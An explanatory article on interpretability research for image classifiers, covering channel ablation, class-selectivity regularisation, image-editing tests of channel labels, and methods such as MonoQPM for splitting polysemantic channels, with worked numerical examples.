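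How much a network depends on single channels varies with how it is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with channel dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's channels in each round of training. The largest losses in class accuracy from removing a channel were considerably smaller in this network. The layer also had far fewer interpretable channels, as measured by Network Dissection, and the network was 2 points less accurate. Batch normalisation likewise spread the information about each class over more channels.

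### Removing the channels behind one scene

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then measured accuracy on other images. For "ski resort", the four most important channels had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

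| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Twenty channels thus carry nearly all the evidence for ski resorts in this layer, and recognising the other classes hardly depends on them. Other classes show a similar pattern. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by just 3.6 points.

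The researchers chose the channels by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. The labels suit a ski resort, but people can find a reason why almost any outdoor object belongs in a holiday scene. A harder test would be to choose channels by their labels alone and predict which classes the network will recognise less accurately without them.

Bau and colleagues also found that the channels with the highest IoU tended to be important to many classes, which fits the example of the fur detector. A channel for snow can help the network recognise several kinds of winter scene, so it may match its concept well and still have low class selectivity.

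In a network that generates images, researchers can compare a channel's label directly with what changes in the image when they remove the channel. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree channels from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door channels added doors to buildings, for instance in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. These labels therefore describe what the channels do in the network. In a classifier, removing a tree channel changes only the class scores, so the effect can be consistent with the label "tree", but there is no output image to check for missing trees.

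### Do networks need selective channels?

Removing a channel from a finished network may understate its importance if other channels do the same job. Suppose the score for "bedroom" is 3 points ahead of the next class, and two nearly identical bed channels contribute 2 points each to this lead. Removing one of them reduces the lead to 1 and leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both reduces it to −1 and changes the prediction. Someone who removed one channel at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study in which removing single units showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing many together suggested a mild one.

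Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training, with the loss

L = CE − α · SI

where CE is the usual classification loss and SI is the average selectivity index, first over the channels of each layer and then over the layers. A negative α makes channels less selective for classes, and a positive α makes them more selective.

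Without the extra term, a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was as accurate as the one trained without the term. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. In the ResNet-18, even the smallest increase measurably reduced accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25 per cent. PICNN, which ties filters to classes only in the last convolutional layer, lost far less accuracy.

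Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the networks had moved class information from single channels into mixtures of channels. They searched each layer for the weighted sums of channels with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the information had not simply moved into mixtures. In the last two, where most labelling takes place, the best sums stayed about as selective as before, so the information may well have moved there.

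### How far the results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing overall accuracy with accuracy on single classes. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the finding that selective channels matter little to overall accuracy, but removing the bed channel can still greatly reduce accuracy on bedrooms. The result from Leavitt and Morcos is compatible with both findings, because a network that has learned a bed channel can depend on it even if another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one.

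Researchers still disagree about what to study. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to explain networks in general or assumes that more selective channels make a better network. But to learn what one labelled channel does in a particular network, it makes sense to remove that channel and look at each class separately, because overall accuracy would hide most of the effect.

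### Editing the object out of the picture

In a recent test, *LINE* changed the image instead of the network. It used an image model to remove the labelled object from photographs of scenes, and the activations of the volcano and steam train channels in a ResNet-50 fell almost to zero.

Other channels gave less clear results. For channel 489, most of the edits worked, but the activation rose in one of six photographs. For channels 168 and 1099, the editing model failed to remove the object from some photographs, so a person has to inspect every pair. The researchers also chose channels that respond strongly to their labels, so their examples show that a label can pass the test, but not how often labels do.

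*LINE* calls this a causal analysis, but it is causal only in the sense used in *Curve Detectors*, because it tests what makes the channel respond, not the channel's causal role in the network. The test measures only the channel's own value and does not use the weights that lead from the channel to the classes. The imaginary channel 17, for example, responds to bird heads but adds the same amount to the scores for birds, lorries and kettles. Editing out the bird's head would reduce the channel's value from about 4.0 to 0.2, so the label would pass the test even though the channel affects no prediction.

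Testing how much a labelled channel contributes to the "volcano" score would require editing the volcano out of a photograph, restoring only that channel's original feature map, and measuring how much of the score returned. Comparing the score before and after the edit would not be enough, because the edit changes many channels at once and the score reflects all of them.

### Splitting one channel into two

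When a channel responds to two unrelated things, removing it mixes their effects. Hesse and colleagues therefore split such channels in a trained network, changing the weights so that each concept gets its own channel, which researchers can then remove or visualise separately. An earlier method, PURE (2024), sorted a channel's responses by the lower channels that had produced them but did not change the network.

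They first look for channels that contribute substantially to the scores of at least two classes. Such a channel may still have a single meaning. A channel for dog fur, for instance, would contribute to many breeds. To tell the difference, they calculate how much each channel i in the layer below contributes to the channel under study:

r_i = Σ_positions x_i · g_i

Here x_i is the value of the lower channel and g_i is the rate at which the upper channel's total changes with it. The method averages these numbers over the training images of one class to get that class's relevance vector. If the vectors of two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, the method treats the channel as polysemantic for those classes.

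Suppose a channel responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and receives input from three lower channels, which respond to glowing lines, white bumps and dark backgrounds. The lower channels contribute on average 6, 0 and 2 for clocks, and 0, 6 and 2 for cauliflowers. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 4/40 = 0.1, so the method splits the channel.

It replaces the channel with three copies and deletes some of the incoming connections from each. The first copy loses the connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both still receive the shared input, which the network would now count twice. The third copy, called the residual channel, keeps only the shared input and enters the sum with a weight of −1:

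| Channel | Inputs kept | On clocks | On cauliflowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lines, bumps, background | 8 | 8 |
| New channel 1 | lines, background | 8 | 2 |
| New channel 2 | bumps, background | 2 | 8 |
| Residual | background | 2 | 2 |
| New 1 + new 2 − residual | | 8 + 2 − 2 = 8 | 2 + 8 − 2 = 8 |

This works for any image. If P is the input that matters mainly for clocks, Q the input that matters mainly for cauliflowers and R everything else, then

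(P + R) + (Q + R) − R = P + Q + R

which is the original total. A constant in the original filter causes no difficulty, because it is part of R.

The addition has to come before the network sets negative totals to zero. For an image with P = 4, Q = −6 and R = 1, the original total is −1, which becomes 0. Setting negative values to zero in each new channel first would instead give 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, which would change the network's output.

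### A clock and a cauliflower

A real example is channel 1660 in the layer before the classifier of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its relevance vectors for "digital clock" and "cauliflower" have a similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel behaved much like the original on clocks and hardly responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Images generated to excite the original channel showed parts of clocks and cauliflower patterns. Images for the new channels were cleaner, although faint cauliflower patterns remained for the clock channel.

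Hesse and colleagues then split every channel in this layer that met their criterion. These are the average activations on test images, as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

| Images | New channel 1 | New channel 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The averages can be negative because the values are measured before the step that sets negative totals to zero. By the addition above, each row should add up to exactly 100 per cent, but the rows add up to 105 and 104, so something else must also affect the averages. The discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the two new channels, and the split clearly separates the two classes.

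It is less certain that the method separates two concepts. A channel for "bird" might receive its input mainly from a beak channel in one species and from a wing channel in another. The similarity between its relevance vectors for the two species could then fall below the threshold, even though one label covers both. The method would also miss two unrelated things that occur in the same class, because it compares averages over classes. Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 partly because similar vectors tended to go with classes of similar meaning. Channel 1660 falls only just below that threshold. They present the method as a proof of concept and expect it to work best in late layers.

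The split leaves the network's predictions as they were, so accuracy can't show whether it was a good one.

### MonoQPM: splitting the channels of a readable network

In November 2026, Norrenbrock and colleagues split the channels of QPM, the network in which each class score is the sum of a few shared channels. They argue that its last layer has no superposition, because each class uses whole channels rather than mixtures of them with different weights. The channels are still polysemantic, so QPM is useful for studying polysemanticity separately from superposition.

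The MonoQPM method handles each channel separately. It collects the training images that the network classified correctly and whose class uses the channel. For each image, it records the fraction of positions with activations above zero in each channel of the earlier layers. These fractions depend only on the signs of the activations. Two standard statistical methods then reduce each image's fractions to a single number. If the channel responds to gulls and sparrows through different routes in the network, the numbers for their images should form two clusters.

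The method chooses the number of clusters by fitting mixtures of bell curves and applying a criterion that penalises extra curves. Each cluster counts as one concept. A class belongs to a concept if its images have a high enough average probability of falling in that cluster. With two concepts, the minimum is 0.25, so a class can belong to both. In one bird channel, the white seabirds formed one cluster and the sparrows another. The parakeet auklet belonged to both, with average probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34.

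Suppose this channel has the value 6 on a photograph of a gull. QPM adds 6 to the score of every class that uses the channel, including the sparrows. MonoQPM finds which of these classes the whole network scores highest. If that class is a gull, the seabird concept keeps the value 6, and the sparrow concept gets the value the channel has when it detects nothing, for example 0. The gull's score does not change, so the network's first choice stays the same, but the sparrows lose the 6 points they had received by mistake. Norrenbrock and colleagues call such mistaken support interference.

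### Measuring interference with prediction sets

The first choice never changes, so a decrease in interference would not affect accuracy. Norrenbrock and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, the technique with which CHiQPM returns sets that contain the right class at a chosen rate. In the version called adaptive prediction sets, the score of a class is the total probability of all classes at least as likely as itself. For a rate of 88 per cent, the threshold is set so that the right class's score is at or below it on 88 per cent of a separate collection of calibration images. The set for a new image contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

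Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and a photograph gets these probabilities:

| Class | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tern | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sparrow A | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Sparrow B | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Sparrow C | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The set contains the gull, the tern and sparrow A. If less interference reduces the three sparrows to a total of 0.03, the gull rises to about 0.73 and the tern to 0.24. The tern's score is then 0.97, so only the gull remains in the set. In practice, calibration would also produce a new threshold that keeps the rate at 88 per cent, so a fair comparison is between set sizes at the same rate.

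On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets at 88 per cent were 66 per cent as large as those of the QPM from which it was made. A second measure, called fuzziness, does not depend on the chosen rate. For each wrong class, it takes the share of calibration images on which the right class had an equal or worse score, and adds up these shares. Lower is better. With adaptive prediction sets and a ResNet-50, the results were:

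| Network | Birds | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.05 | 3.05 | 5.49 |
| QPM | 2.75 | 3.82 | 20.46 |
| QPM, channels split by class similarity | 2.00 | 2.71 | 17.03 |
| MonoQPM | 1.97 | 2.69 | 16.45 |

On ImageNet, fuzziness fell by 20 per cent, which is less than one might expect from the reduction in set size at 88 per cent. MonoQPM is slightly better than the ordinary network on the two smaller collections but still three times as fuzzy on ImageNet.

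Rescaling QPM's scores improved adaptive prediction sets only by making another kind of prediction set worse. MonoQPM improved both kinds on all the datasets in the table, so greater confidence alone would not produce the whole improvement.

The third row comes from a simple method that groups each channel's classes by how similar their weights were in the ordinary network, without using any information about what the channel responds to in images. On ImageNet, this method achieved 3.4 of MonoQPM's 4.0 points of improvement, although it made the other kind of prediction set slightly worse. Smaller sets therefore show that the channels had been supporting unrelated classes, but they are weaker evidence that each part of a split channel now stands for one visible thing. MonoQPM also uses the class scores to decide which concept is present, so its concepts are not independent detectors that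 can be tested on new pictures.

### Birds and cars in the same channel

To create a test with a known answer, Norrenbrock and colleagues combined the 200 bird species of CUB-2011 with the 196 car models of Stanford Cars in a dataset they call CUBCars. Birds and cars share hardly any visible features except colour, and colour varies within a car model, so a channel used for both birds and cars almost certainly has at least two meanings.

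When trained on this collection, QPM used many of its 50 channels for both birds and cars. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every such channel, in all three convolutional networks tested, without information about which collection each class came from. The simple grouping by class similarity did almost as well but left some birds and cars together.

This is strong evidence that the method can find an obvious mixture. Separating a gull's head from a sparrow's is harder, and the right answer is unknown. MonoQPM found an average of 2.58 concepts per channel in the bird network. Clustering features from DINOv3, a vision transformer, instead of the network's own activation signs gave 4.26, with almost the same fuzziness. The number of concepts found therefore depends on the method as well as the channel.

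### Why readable wiring left the channels mixed

In QPM, a channel's effect on the class scores is clear without an ablation, which is true of few networks. Removing a channel lowers the score of each class that uses it by the channel's value and leaves the other scores unchanged. But this wiring did not make the channels monosemantic, because the training loss falls when a channel has a high value on images of any class that uses it, whether or not those images have anything in common. Detecting a shared feature, such as a red eye, is often the easiest way to achieve this, but detecting two or three unrelated features also works.

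The problem grows with the number of classes per channel. On average, an ImageNet channel in QPM serves 100 classes, and MonoQPM split it into 4.93 concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that a person could not name one thing that is equally important to 100 classes either. Giving each class fewer channels, or giving the network more channels, reduced the number of concepts per channel, but never to one. A designer who wants one label per channel therefore has to supplement the wiring, for example with a loss that penalises mixed responses, or split the channels afterwards.
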